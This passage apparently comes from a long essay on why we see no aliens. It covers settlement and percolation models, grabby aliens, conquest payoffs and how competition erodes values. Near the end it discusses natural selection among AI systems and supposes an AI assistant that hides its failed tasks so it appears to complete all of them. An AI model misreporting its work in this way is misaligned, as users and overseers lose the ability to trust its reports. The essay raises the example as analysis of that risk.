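Newman and Sagan also consider zero population growth. The wave then gets slower as the same number of people spread over more space. If n = 2, the wave's radius is proportional to t^(1/8), so it takes 256 times as long to travel twice as far. The nearest civilisation would need to last about 13 billion years, nearly the age of the universe, to reach the Earth.

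But "zero growth" here applies to the civilisation as a whole, so a new colony can fill up only if other worlds permanently lose people. If each full planet instead keeps its population steady by replacing its emigrants, and new colonies grow until they are full, the total population rises with every new colony and the first model applies. Sustainable life on every planet is therefore not enough to produce the very slow spread of the second model.

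People who had almost stopped ageing might have a particular reason to stay at home. Newman and Sagan point out that they would need very strict population control, and that those who avoided dangerous voyages would tend to live longest. Over time, selection could favour a cautious society with no wish to colonise. But this selection would operate only at home, because the descendants of the few who left would populate the new worlds. In all of these cases intelligence could last indefinitely, and we would miss it only because it was far away.

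### Patchy settlement

Colonists might also spread across most of the Galaxy but leave gaps. In 1998 Geoffrey Landis modelled settlement as percolation, the way a liquid seeps through a porous material. In his model, ships have a limited range, and some colonies start new ones while the rest permanently stop expanding. If too few colonies continue, expansion ends after a finite number of settlements. If enough continue, settlement spreads without limit, but colonies that have stopped can surround empty regions, and the Earth might be in one. On a simple cubic grid, where each site has six neighbours, settlement spreads without limit only if each colony's chance of continuing is above about 31%.

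Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues object that models like this treat the stars as fixed. Stars near the Sun move at about 30 km per second, or about 100 light-years in a million years, so a colony with no suitable world in range can wait for one to drift closer. Even with very slow ships, settlement would cross the Galaxy within about 300 million years. Newman and Sagan's model has the same problem. Stars move about 30 times faster than its wave of settlement advances, so they would carry settled planets ahead of the wave.

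The gaps could instead be temporary. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues assume that each settlement lasts for an average time Tₛ and that it takes an average time T_l to launch a ship to another suitable world. This leads to the same kind of equation as the earlier one for worlds that lose and regain their technology. If Tₛ is greater than T_l, the fraction X of suitable worlds that have settlements levels off at

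X = 1 − T_l/Tₛ.

Suppose only 3% of planetary systems are suitable, ships have a range of 10 light-years, and each settlement lasts a million years. T_l is then about 350,000 years, so about 65% of suitable worlds have settlements at any time. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues estimate that a suitable world would have roughly a one in ten chance of staying empty for a million years. We could therefore live in a widely settled Galaxy without having had visitors recently.

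A longer absence is much harder to explain. In their formula, the chance that a suitable world stays empty for a time t is exp(−Xt/T_l), which is about one in 160 million for ten million years. But visitors from long ago might have left no trace that we would recognise, and the Earth may not be suitable for them. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues call the possibility that good worlds are hard to find the Aurora effect, after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson in which settlers cannot live on a planet that had seemed habitable.

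They also ran 117 simulations, each with 10,000 suitable systems. In one, settlements lasted 125,000 years on average but took about 210,000 years to found another, so the formula implied that they would all die out. Clusters survived anyway where suitable systems happened to be close together and could keep resettling one another. This run covered only about 6 million years, so it is weak evidence that such clusters could last for billions.

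A lineage could therefore remain intelligent for much longer than any of its settlements lasts. But in the model, a settlement is dead once it can no longer launch ships, even if the cause is a permanent change in its culture. People on such a world might be as intelligent as ever, and new settlers would find it occupied, so the fraction X is not the fraction of worlds with intelligent life.

### Turning inwards or waiting

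According to two further proposals, advanced civilisations would benefit from being quiet. The futurist John Smart suggested in 2012 that such civilisations use space, time, energy and matter ever more efficiently, until they do their thinking in extremely dense objects resembling black holes. He calls this transcension. The parts of a smaller computer can communicate faster, since light takes about 40 milliseconds to travel the width of the Earth but about 0.003 milliseconds to travel 1 km.

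Transcension would hide intelligence from us and might also replace the original species with something very different. But greater efficiency doesn't remove the reason to expand. A civilisation that can do more with each tonne of matter may still want more matter, and it could build many small computers around different stars.

In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed that civilisations might instead be waiting. This is called the aestivation hypothesis, after the dormancy of some animals in hot weather. Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" V* describes the idea as aliens sleeping until the universe improves.

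It relies on Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers need to erase information for tasks such as correcting errors. The radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but it will become about 10³⁰ times colder as the universe expands. The same energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits, so a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible might gather resources and wait for more than a trillion years.

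Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the calculation assumes a computer can get rid of its disorder only by heating the cosmic background. But today's universe also contains huge amounts of matter that is far from its most disordered state. A computer can transfer one bit of disorder to that matter for each bit it erases. Waiting does not improve this rate, so the main physical reason to wait disappears.

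Even a civilisation that chose to wait would have reasons to be active first. Stars constantly give off energy that it might prefer to save, so it would benefit from collecting their matter before going to sleep, and we might see the effects. Something would also have to guard the sleepers and wake them. Even if the risk of failure were a constant one in a trillion per year, the sleepers would have only a 37% chance of lasting a trillion years.

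## Can civilisations that stop growing survive those that do not?

A civilisation that stops expanding may have neighbours that continue. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each hold one planetary system, and all but one stop expanding. If that one doubles its territory every million years, it will hold about a million systems after 20 million years. The other 999 civilisations' share of all settled systems will have fallen from 99.9% to 0.1%.

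The selection argument for expansion applies differential growth to territory. If all civilisations but one stop growing, the one that keeps expanding gains on the rest, so a preference for stopping is not evolutionarily stable in this case. Growth can't stay exponential for long if nothing travels faster than light. But even if the expanding civilisation's territory grew only with the cube of time, its share of the total would approach 100%.

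However, the expanding civilisation has outnumbered the other 999 without taking anything from them, much as bacteria outnumber elephants without driving them out. Being outnumbered means that the 999 have little effect on what fills most of the Galaxy. Whether their lineages, intelligence and values last depends on whether expanders would take the territory they already have.

### How many expanders does it take?

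The selection argument needs only one group that expands, so to avoid its conclusion, everyone who could expand would have to choose not to. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, object that such a universal choice assumes a "uniformity of motive". Among humans alone, they expect that space enthusiasts, some religious groups and people who want to fill the universe with value would set out if they could. Criminals and oppressed groups might leave to escape. *Fermi's Paradox* also argues that we should prefer explanations of the silence that need few independent causes. A universal decision to stop needs a separate cause in every civilisation.

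A small group might be able to afford a very large expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated what it would take to send self-copying probes from the solar system to every galaxy within reach. Machines would take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. Fixed launchers would then fire the probes, which would need fuel only to slow down at the other end. Each probe would carry a replicator, a device that can build copies of itself from local material. The table shows how long the swarm would have to collect the Sun's energy to power all the launches:

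| Rocket used for braking | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time needed with 30 g replicators | Time needed with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |

Nobody knows how to build a 30 g replicator, and the results depend heavily on the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust in space. With ten times as many large dust grains, getting beyond our local group of galaxies would be difficult. But a civilisation that lasted a million years would have the resources for even the 500-tonne version.

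Some astronomers expected selection to favour less expansionist civilisations. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) quotes Michael Papagiannis, who thought that only civilisations that replaced material growth with other goals would survive. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves with their own weapons, so the ones that last long enough to settle the Galaxy are the least likely to be imperialists.

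This could greatly reduce the number of expanding civilisations, but it would have to remove all of them, and even a peaceful civilisation might settle empty systems.

### Competition at the frontier

Hanson asks how settlers would behave after a wave of settlement had travelled a long way. Each colony grows at an "oasis", such as a star with useful asteroids, and then launches "seeds" to start colonies further out. Hanson assumes that settlers' values vary, that colonies make their own decisions, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first keeps the oasis.

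The colonies at the front will then be descendants of whoever travelled fastest. The average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R/(C × A),

where R is the resources it has built up, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. The winning strategy covers the most distance per year, including the time spent growing at each oasis, while keeping G at 1 or more.

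Suppose that each flight covers 100 light-years at half the speed of light and that one seed in 1,000 survives. A colony can launch 1,000 seeds after growing for 100 years, and this number doubles every ten years. If each colony launches as soon as it can send 1,000 seeds, its descendants advance 100 light-years every 300 years. If each colony waits another ten years, it can launch 2,000 seeds and found two colonies on average, but its descendants take 310 years to advance the same distance. After ten flights, they arrive 100 years later than the descendants of colonies that did not wait, and find the best oases taken. Colonies at the very front therefore launch as soon as one seed will survive on average, giving up further growth to leave sooner.

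Settlers would also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the risk per light-year raises this to one in a million. A colony should therefore be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers use whatever supports rapid growth, and those who fall behind the frontier try to catch up with it instead of building lasting civilisations. The frontier could have passed long ago and missed the solar system. If so, we might find a wall of activity in the distance, a shortage of the most useful resources nearby, and perhaps some abandoned mines.

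But the settlers who win the frontier don't necessarily displace everyone behind it. Hanson acknowledges that slower waves of settlers with different preferences might follow the first and live on what it left. The model also assumes that whoever lands first on an oasis keeps it, so the fast settlers never conquer anyone. A civilisation that had stopped growing before they arrived would keep its home only because of this assumption.

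Armstrong and Sandberg also doubt that selection would have time to work. Hanson's settlers make many short journeys, so their behaviour can change over many generations. But if probes flew straight to distant galaxies, two or three generations could reach almost every star. Sandberg (2018) adds in *Space races* that even very fast expansion would use only a small fraction of the resources it reached. An exception is a race in which everyone already travels at the highest safe speed, because each extra probe is then another chance to win.

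### Grabby aliens

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how common expanding civilisations are. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, prevents civilisations like ours from arising there, and keeps expanding until it meets another grabby civilisation. Their model has three parameters.

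One parameter is the power n, where the chance that a grabby civilisation has arisen in a given region by time t is proportional to tⁿ, as in the hard-steps model. Hanson and colleagues estimated n from the gaps between events on Earth, which is habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. If e hard steps divide this time evenly, each gap should last about 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Using the 1.1 billion habitable years that remain as the gap gives an estimate of 3.9 steps, and using the 0.4 billion years before life appeared gives 12.5. They chose 6 as a middle value for n and treated 3 to 12 as plausible.

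Another parameter, k, sets how soon grabby civilisations appear. To estimate k, the researchers assumed that the present date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is a typical time for one to begin. This requires only that humans could become grabby, not that we will.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the last parameter, the speed of expansion, from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. A civilisation that began a billion light-years away and expanded at 90% of the speed of light would reach us only about 110 million years after we could first see it. At 10% of the speed of light, it would take another 9 billion years. (These figures ignore the expansion of the universe.) If grabby civilisations are common and slow, we should therefore see some, whereas if they are fast, most of those we could have seen would already be here, and we would not have evolved. Hanson and colleagues conclude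 that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

With these values, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe. There is about one per million galaxies, and each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants became grabby, they would meet another grabby civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The meeting would take about twice as long if our descendants stayed at home, because the others would have to cover the whole distance.

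Quiet civilisations, which either never become grabby or have not done so yet, would have to be much more common than grabby ones for us to find any nearby. With n = 6, we would expect at least one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our Galaxy only if there were over 10,000 quiet civilisations for each grabby one. To expect one there now, the ratio would have to be over 10 million, assuming that each lasts a million years. If one quiet civilisation in 100 became grabby, we would expect only about 0.01 others in the Galaxy's whole history. Finding many quiet neighbours would therefore suggest that civilisations very rarely start to expand, perhaps because they can't.

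### Are humans really early?

The main argument for the model is that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. Most stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times longer. If a civilisation takes six hard steps to evolve, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long is about a million times as likely to produce one, so nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future. Grabby civilisations would explain why we appeared early, because they would have taken all the space by then and left no room for new civilisations to evolve.

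This is compatible with *Fermi's Paradox*, which gives evidence that the Earth is younger than most Earth-like planets, because that comparison covers only planets that already exist. The Earth could have formed later than most of them, and our civilisation could still be early among all those that would ever arise if nobody stopped them.

A better objection is that small, long-lived stars may be poor places for life, because of flares or because their planets lose their atmospheres. If no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humans are still among the earliest 11% or so with n = 6 hard steps, but that is not very surprising. n could also be much lower if Mills and colleagues are right that evolution on Earth was mostly delayed by unsuitable conditions. Hanson and colleagues reply that their explanation works for any kind of life, whereas ruling out small stars assumes that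 life elsewhere needs conditions like ours.

The researchers used our date to set k, so the model's agreement with that date is not an independent test. Our early date also does not show that expansion is the cause, since anything that stopped new civilisations from appearing later would have the same effect.

Expansion might also be hard to see. Ivliev argues that the silence is evidence against conspicuous civilisations but does not rule out quiet expansion by machines. Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking over the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. Hanson and colleagues accept that if we have failed to notice grabby civilisations, we can't use the empty sky to estimate their speed.

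Finally, the model does not cover what happens to a quiet civilisation when a grabby one arrives. It assumes that quiet civilisations do not block expansion, so it can't show whether they could defend themselves.

### When would conquest pay?

Suppose two civilisations each have territory worth V, and conquering the other costs K. A conqueror always defeats a civilisation that has stopped. If both try to conquer, each pays K and has an even chance of ending up with everything. The payoffs to the civilisation on the left are:

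| | against one that has stopped | against a conqueror |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | V | 0 |
| Conquer | 2V − K | V − K |

Stopping is evolutionarily stable if K is greater than V, because a conqueror among stopped civilisations then scores 2V − K, which is less than the V that they score. If V is 10 and K is 15, the conqueror scores 5 and the stopped civilisations score 10. If K is only 4, the conqueror scores 16 and conquest spreads, even though a population of conquerors averages 6 and each would score 10 if they all stopped.

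Sandberg suggests that defenders could make conquest even less attractive by destroying their resources before an invader could use them. The conqueror's payoff against a civilisation that has stopped growing then falls from 2V − K to V − K, so conquest loses whenever K is above zero. But the defender must be willing to carry out the threat even when it might prefer to surrender.

Defence may also take fewer resources than attack. The podcast host Rob Wiblin describes an analysis of war between galaxies by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. A laser beam gives no warning, but an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees where its target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then a moving habitat could be almost anywhere. A missile can steer towards its target, but at 90% of the speed of light it arrives about 280,000 years after the light from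 its launch, so the defender has that much warning and only needs to push the missile slightly off course.

Invasion is harder still because invaders have to carry the fuel they need to slow down, as Millidge explains in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a 30 g replicator travelling at 80% of the speed of light needs a 15-tonne fusion rocket to stop. Conquering a defended galaxy would probably take far more than the tiny replicator that may be enough to settle an empty one.

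If attack takes 100 times the resources of defence, a civilisation that devotes 2% of its territory's value to defence forces an attacker to use twice what the territory is worth to conquer it. This holds for attackers of any size. A huge empire might have enough resources for the war, but it would still use more than it gained.

The defender's advantage depends on preparation. Wiblin describes a defender with advanced technology, a network of sensors, and a population spread across billions of moving habitats. A civilisation that stopped growing on one planet would have none of this protection. Wiblin estimates that a galaxy's combined lasers could deliver 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. An attacker that valued destruction for its own sake might also attack regardless of the resources required.

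In Nautilus, Torres argues that settling the universe could lead to conflict and make human extinction more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that this picture of conflict is largely flawed. Nobody has fought such a war, so the case for strong defence rests on physics and guesses about technology.

### Prior claims and distance

If defence is strong, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. This protects a civilisation that expands for a while and then stops, but one that never leaves home holds only its home system. It may survive surrounded by territory that others have claimed, with nowhere to go if its star dies.

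Armstrong and Sandberg describe how fear of rivals could push even contented civilisations to expand. Each might prefer to leave the universe empty but fear that others will take its resources and use them against it. The safest response is to take those resources first. Restraint is then strategically unstable, though the fear would be less reasonable if defence took few resources.

Distance protects a civilisation that has stopped growing for longer. The universe is expanding so quickly that a probe launched today at half the speed of light could never reach galaxies now more than about 4 billion light-years away. In about 100 billion years, travel between galaxy clusters will be impossible, so a civilisation that survived until then would face threats only from neighbours in its own cluster.

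### Controlling splinter groups

A civilisation that decides to stop growing also has to prevent its own members from expanding. Suppose each settlement has a one in a million chance per year of producing a group that escapes and resumes expanding. A civilisation with one settlement has a 99% chance of avoiding this for 10,000 years. With 1,000 settlements, the chance is about one in 22,000. Spreading out makes a civilisation harder to destroy, but it also makes a decision to stop growing harder to enforce.

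Catching an escaped group may be impractical. If the group leaves at 80% of the speed of light and pursuers set out 1,000 years later at 99%, they catch up about 4,200 light-years away. If the group travels at 98%, the chase covers about 97,000 light-years, nearly the width of the Galaxy. The pursuers must also know which way the group went.

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation could send "police probes" ahead to every place where a splinter group might settle. The probes could leave the resources untouched and prevent anyone else from using them. The civilisation would have to spread across the universe to stop others from settling it, and the probes would have to remain loyal.

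Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg says that people will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so we may want to settle some rules for all our descendants before then. Early agreements could prevent expansion only if something still enforced them after people had dispersed.

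### Probes that mutate

Self-copying probes might stop spreading by accident. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that small manufacturing errors would build up as each probe made the next. In Kowald's simple model, a probe's quality after n generations is 0.95ⁿ, and it can no longer copy itself once this falls below 0.1, which happens after 45 generations. With stars 5 light-years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light-years from home. Their spread also slows, because the first copy takes 500 years to make and the 40th takes about 15,000.

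Designers could prevent this with better quality checks, as living cells do. Kowald thinks they wouldn't, because checks take time and people with limited lifespans care mainly about nearby stars. But a single more patient civilisation would be an exception. Probes that made long journeys would also need to be copied only a few times, and quality in Kowald's model is still 86% after three generations.

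Mutation could also turn some probes into predators that use other probes as raw material. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) simulated this across a network of stars and found that large numbers of the original probes could survive. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, point out that predators could probably also use ordinary material such as asteroids. If x is the number of original probes and y the number of predators, their equations are

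dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx.

The originals multiply at a rate α, and a small fraction B turn into predators. The terms with xy describe predators consuming originals. Predators break down at a rate γ but also use ordinary material to multiply at a rate A. If A is greater than γ, their numbers keep growing even without prey. In the model, they drive the originals to extinction and then spread exponentially.

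A civilisation could therefore cause an expansion that nobody intended. Suppose it sends out self-copying probes with an instruction to stop after visiting the nearest 1,000 stars, and copying errors delete the instruction once in every million copies. If the probes make a billion copies, about 1,000 will lack the instruction, and selection favours those. They might have no general intelligence and take no account of the payoffs of war. Their neighbours would then need to be able to destroy them, because making conquest unprofitable would not deter them.

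### Which assumptions decide the result?

The claim that expanders will outnumber everyone else needs few assumptions. At least one lineage must be able to expand, and nobody must stop it. The claim that they will displace everyone else also depends on the balance between attack and defence:

| Situation | Likely result for civilisations that stop |
|---|---|
| Nobody expands, or someone prevents it everywhere | They keep their share |
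| Some expand, but conquest costs more than it gains | They survive as a tiny minority |
| Some expand, and conquest pays | They lose their territory unless they have a powerful ally or are out of reach |
| Expanders ignore costs | They survive only if they can physically defeat an attack |

If defence has as large an advantage as Millidge suggests, the second row is the most likely outcome for a civilisation that is already dispersed and well armed when expanders arrive. The survival of a civilisation that stops on its home planet depends much more on how far away its neighbours are and what they want.

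## Does competition erode the values of intelligent successors?

A civilisation that wins every contest with its neighbours may still lose its values. Its lineage would survive and its intelligence might increase, but competition among its own members could favour those who devote the fewest resources to anything except growth.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explains how competition could erode the values of intelligent successors. He first rejects the "Panglossian view" that evolution and technology will keep improving life because they have done so in the past. Past progress may have been luck, and our own history can't rule this out because of the observer selection effect. Even if progress was almost inevitable until now, the conditions that produced it may not last. Bostrom argues only that we have no good reason to be confident that progress will continue, and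 he does not predict a decline.

### Outsourcing and endless work

Bostrom describes two ways in which intelligence could continue while everything we value disappears. One begins with uploads, which are copies of human minds running on computers. To compete better, uploads start buying services from specialised programs instead of thinking for themselves, first for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals gradually outcompete uploads that prefer to do their own thinking. The result could be a rich and highly intelligent society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom objects that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth, not that machines would have replaced biological people.

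The scenario assumes that specialised programs work best without forming anything like a human mind. Bostrom accepts that this may be wrong. A program for mathematics might have to work so closely with the programs for language and decision-making that the most efficient combination would be about as complex as a person. We also don't know whether unconscious programs could do all the work of a conscious mind.

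In Bostrom's other scenario, people remain conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work. Humour, friendship, games and art helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help our successors. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom (2014) later added that we shouldn't judge such a life by how we would feel about it. Most of us would hate to work constantly and never see our families, but an upload might enjoy it. If happy workers are more productive, selection could even favour enjoyment, though love and play would still be gone.

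*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) suggests that human values have lasted partly because of things we can't do. For example, nobody can yet hand over all their thinking to a program, so nobody can gain an advantage that way.

### Why enjoyable activities might stop being useful

Our preferences are already poorly adapted to our circumstances. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would accept him, but hardly any men do this. Given enough time, selection would favour people who want children for their own sake or who reject contraception. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious community in which women have averaged nine children.

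Living standards have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Uploads could reverse this, because they could copy themselves within days and the copies would start as adults. If an upload and all its copies each made one copy a week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion after a year. No economy could keep up, so unless someone limited copying, the average income would fall to roughly the cost of running an upload. An upload that spent anything on music could then afford fewer copies than its rivals.

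Some activities that use a lot of resources persist because they are useful as signals. Only a healthy peacock can manage a huge tail, so peahens prefer males that have one. Perhaps future minds would keep poetry and dancing for similar reasons. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt this. First, many such displays exist to attract mates, but uploads can reproduce without sex. Second, auditors might be able to check an upload's abilities with fewer resources than a display would use, as lenders today look at a borrower's bank statements instead of looking for an expensive watch. Third, the displays that survived might not be worth having. For example, in the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in North America, chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

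Play could also be useful in itself, for example if it helps people invent things. In that case, a society that gave it up would grow more slowly, so competition would protect play.

### Is a change in values always a loss?

Hanson has long treated large changes in values as normal. Hunters, farmers and factory workers had quite different values, and each would have disliked much about the societies that came later. He expects our descendants, including artificial ones, to differ from us at least as much, and he is wary of attempts to prevent this. In a 2016 book about a society of uploads, he imagined workers who earn barely enough to keep running but mostly find their lives worth living.

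In more recent essays, Hanson worries about cultural drift, which is almost the opposite of Bostrom's problem. In the past there were many thousands of small societies, and those with harmful customs often died out or copied their neighbours. Today a few large cultures cover most of the world, and famine and war rarely destroy one. Customs can therefore change quickly without anything removing the harmful ones. His main evidence is low birth rates. If he is right, modern values may be temporary because selection has been too weak, and groups with large families may eventually replace everyone else.

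History shows that a lineage can survive great changes in its values, but this doesn't mean that all such changes are acceptable. People who stop defending slavery because they have heard the arguments against it have chosen their new values. But values can also disappear without anyone changing their mind, for example if everyone who enjoys music goes bankrupt.

### Competitive traps

Competition can also make people give up something they all value, even if no one goes bankrupt. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) calls this a multipolar trap. One competitor sacrifices something valuable to get ahead, and the others have to do the same to keep up.

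Suppose ten shops each take $10,000 a week and all close on Sundays. One starts opening on Sundays and wins $500 a week from each of the others. It now takes $14,500 a week and the others take $9,500 each. If they all open on Sundays too, each shop goes back to $10,000, but the shopkeepers have lost their day off.

Alexander names four restraints on these traps. The first is spare resources, since a shopkeeper with large savings can afford to stay closed. The second is physical limits, since nobody can work all day and all night. The third, which Alexander calls utility maximisation, is that competitors often have to give people what they want, because a shop that treats its customers badly will lose them. The fourth is coordination, such as a town law that closes every shop on Sundays. Alexander expects technology to weaken all four. Uploads could copy themselves until they had used up any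 spare resources, machines don't sleep, and businesses would have less reason to please people if machines did most of the buying. The effect on coordination is less clear, because better surveillance could also make agreements easier to enforce.

*Notes From Moloch* quotes Alexander as writing that "the sacrificed value is gone forever". That is too strong for the shops, since the owners could still vote for a Sunday law. But if they had all sold their shops to people who didn't want a day off, nobody would press for the law, and the loss would be much harder to reverse.

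### How quickly would a costly value disappear?

We can use the rule for differential growth to estimate how fast this happens. Suppose one group's wealth grows at 2% a year. Another group could grow just as fast, but it gives up 10% of its growth to pay for things it values, so it grows at 1.8%. The gap is 0.2% a year, and the second group's wealth relative to the first halves every

ln 2/0.002 ≈ 350 years.

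The result is simpler when expressed in terms of total growth instead of time. If the pure competitor has multiplied its wealth by M, a group that gives up a fraction s of its growth has multiplied its own by M^(1 − s). If the two began equal, the spending group now has M^(−s) times the pure competitor's wealth. The table gives this ratio. In the last two rows, M is the factor by which humanity's present energy use would have to grow to match the output of a star and a galaxy, respectively.

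| Growth of the pure competitor | Years at 2% | Spender gives up 1% of growth | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 350 | 93% | 50% | 3% |
| 1 million times | 690 | 87% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 5 trillion times (star) | 1,460 | 75% | 5% | 1 part in 2.2 million |
| 5 × 10²² times (galaxy) | 2,610 | 59% | 0.5% | 1 part in 220 billion |

Values that slow growth only slightly therefore survive much growth, while those that slow it a lot almost vanish. The total amount of growth also limits the erosion. If both groups stop growing once they fill the Galaxy, and each keeps what it has, the ratio between them stops changing.

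As with civilisations that stop expanding, a shrinking share need not mean extinction. In the table, by the time its rival reaches the level of a star, a group that gives up 10% of its growth is about 270 billion times richer than it was at the start. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the rival has used up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. He also doubts that the slower-growing group could protect its property forever.

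### Compete now and spend later

The calculation assumes that the second group's values always put it at a disadvantage. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that the group could wait to act on them. For example, two civilisations might start to settle space at the same time, one wanting to fill the universe with happy people and the other wanting only to spread. The first can send out probes just as fast as the second, and instruct them to start creating happy lives once there is nowhere left to settle.

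The instruction would take up very little space in a probe that already carried star maps and factory designs. Shulman suggested that it might slow the probes by one part in a trillion, which would put them only a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. In an endless universe even this delay would eventually matter, but the expansion of space puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach, so the race ends before the disadvantage can add up.

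Christiano (2013) argues more generally, in *Why might the future be good?*, that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, gain resources and resist attack, whatever they eventually want to do with those resources. Competition would then select for patience rather than selfishness. A group that gives up 10% of its growth for 3,500 years ends up with about a thousandth of the resources of a patient group that gives up none. The patient group can then use its resources however it likes.

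Christiano offers two reasons why patient altruists don't already run the world, even if this argument is right. Animals don't plan for the distant future, so evolution had to give them direct drives to eat and reproduce. People do plan, but they can't pass on their values accurately. A charitable foundation, for example, has to keep hiring new staff, who bring their own values. Machines might copy their values exactly, and selection would then do little to favor one long-term goal over another.

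A patient tyrant would do as well as a patient altruist, though. Christiano is optimistic because people's wishes for the distant future seem to resemble their moral beliefs more than their everyday desires. He admits that this impression comes mainly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

### Values that cannot wait

Many things people care about cannot be postponed. Parents who want their children to have a happy childhood can't delay it for 3,500 years. Christiano accepts that preferences about one's own near future would gradually lose influence, and these make up most of what people want today. The long wait could also be bad in itself if it involved trillions of conscious workers with no time for anything else, but it would matter much less if it involved only small, unconscious probes.

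A group can't postpone following its moral rules either. If it refuses to enslave anyone, it has to do so even while its rivals use slaves. Whether it survives depends on how much growth it gives up. By the time a rival uses as much energy as a star produces, the group would still have three-quarters as much if it had given up 1% of its growth rate, but almost nothing if it had given up 50%.

Some values can also weaken a group's bargaining position. Suppose a rival threatens to kill a million people unless a group hands over a tenth of its territory. A group that cared only about growth might refuse, while one that cared about the people might give in, and giving in would make further threats more likely. But a group known for keeping its promises may find more allies. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

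Other values are hard to copy. Suppose a patient group lets its children choose their own values, and 1% of them in each 30-year generation decide to spend instead of save. After 3,500 years, only about 31% of the group's descendants would still be patient, even if savers and spenders had equally large families. The group could prevent this by controlling what its children want, but it might consider that worse than losing the competition. A group that relies on AI to manage its wealth has a related problem, because it is much easier to specify the goal "make more copies" than to specify what makes a good human life.

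Patient people also have a reason to leave the saving to others. Bostrom points out that a million people may all want there to be happy lives in the distant future, but each contributes so little that they may as well spend their money on something else, and if they all reason this way, none of them will save.

The strategy also works only if spending eventually becomes safe. In the earlier example of strong defence, a civilisation could protect itself with 2% of its territory's value and spend the other 98%. If defence had no advantage, any group that began to spend would be an easier target, so groups might have to postpone spending forever. Even small copying errors could then lead some groups to plan to start spending slightly later. Those groups would gain on the ones that had already started, and selection would keep moving the date back.

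Shulman and Christiano show that competition does not have to destroy a long-term goal if its holders copy it accurately and can defend what they own. Their argument gives much less reason to expect that ordinary human life would be safe in the meantime.

### Selection among AI systems

Developers can copy an AI system exactly, which should make its values easier to preserve. But they also keep changing their systems and replacing the less successful ones. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection applies to anything that competes and varies, including AI. Selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species, so Hendrycks expects the most successful AI systems to have undesirable traits.

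*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" to describe traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. The word does not imply a selfish motive. For example, an AI behaves selfishly in this sense if it helps people build a more intelligent system that they find harder to understand.

At present, people decide which AI systems spread. Companies keep the models that customers pay for and withdraw the ones that cause trouble. This resembles dog breeding more than the evolution of wolves, and people have bred dogs to be friendly and useful. If AI systems could copy themselves and earn their own resources, selection would much more directly favour systems that disregard people.

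But breeders can select only for what they notice. Suppose one AI assistant completes 90% of its tasks and reports the other 10% as failures. Another completes 85% and hides its failures, so it seems to complete them all. A customer who can't check the work will choose the second. People can therefore spread a trait that harms them even while they are in charge.

### Training language models to win customers and votes

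El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models learn from an audience's choices. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

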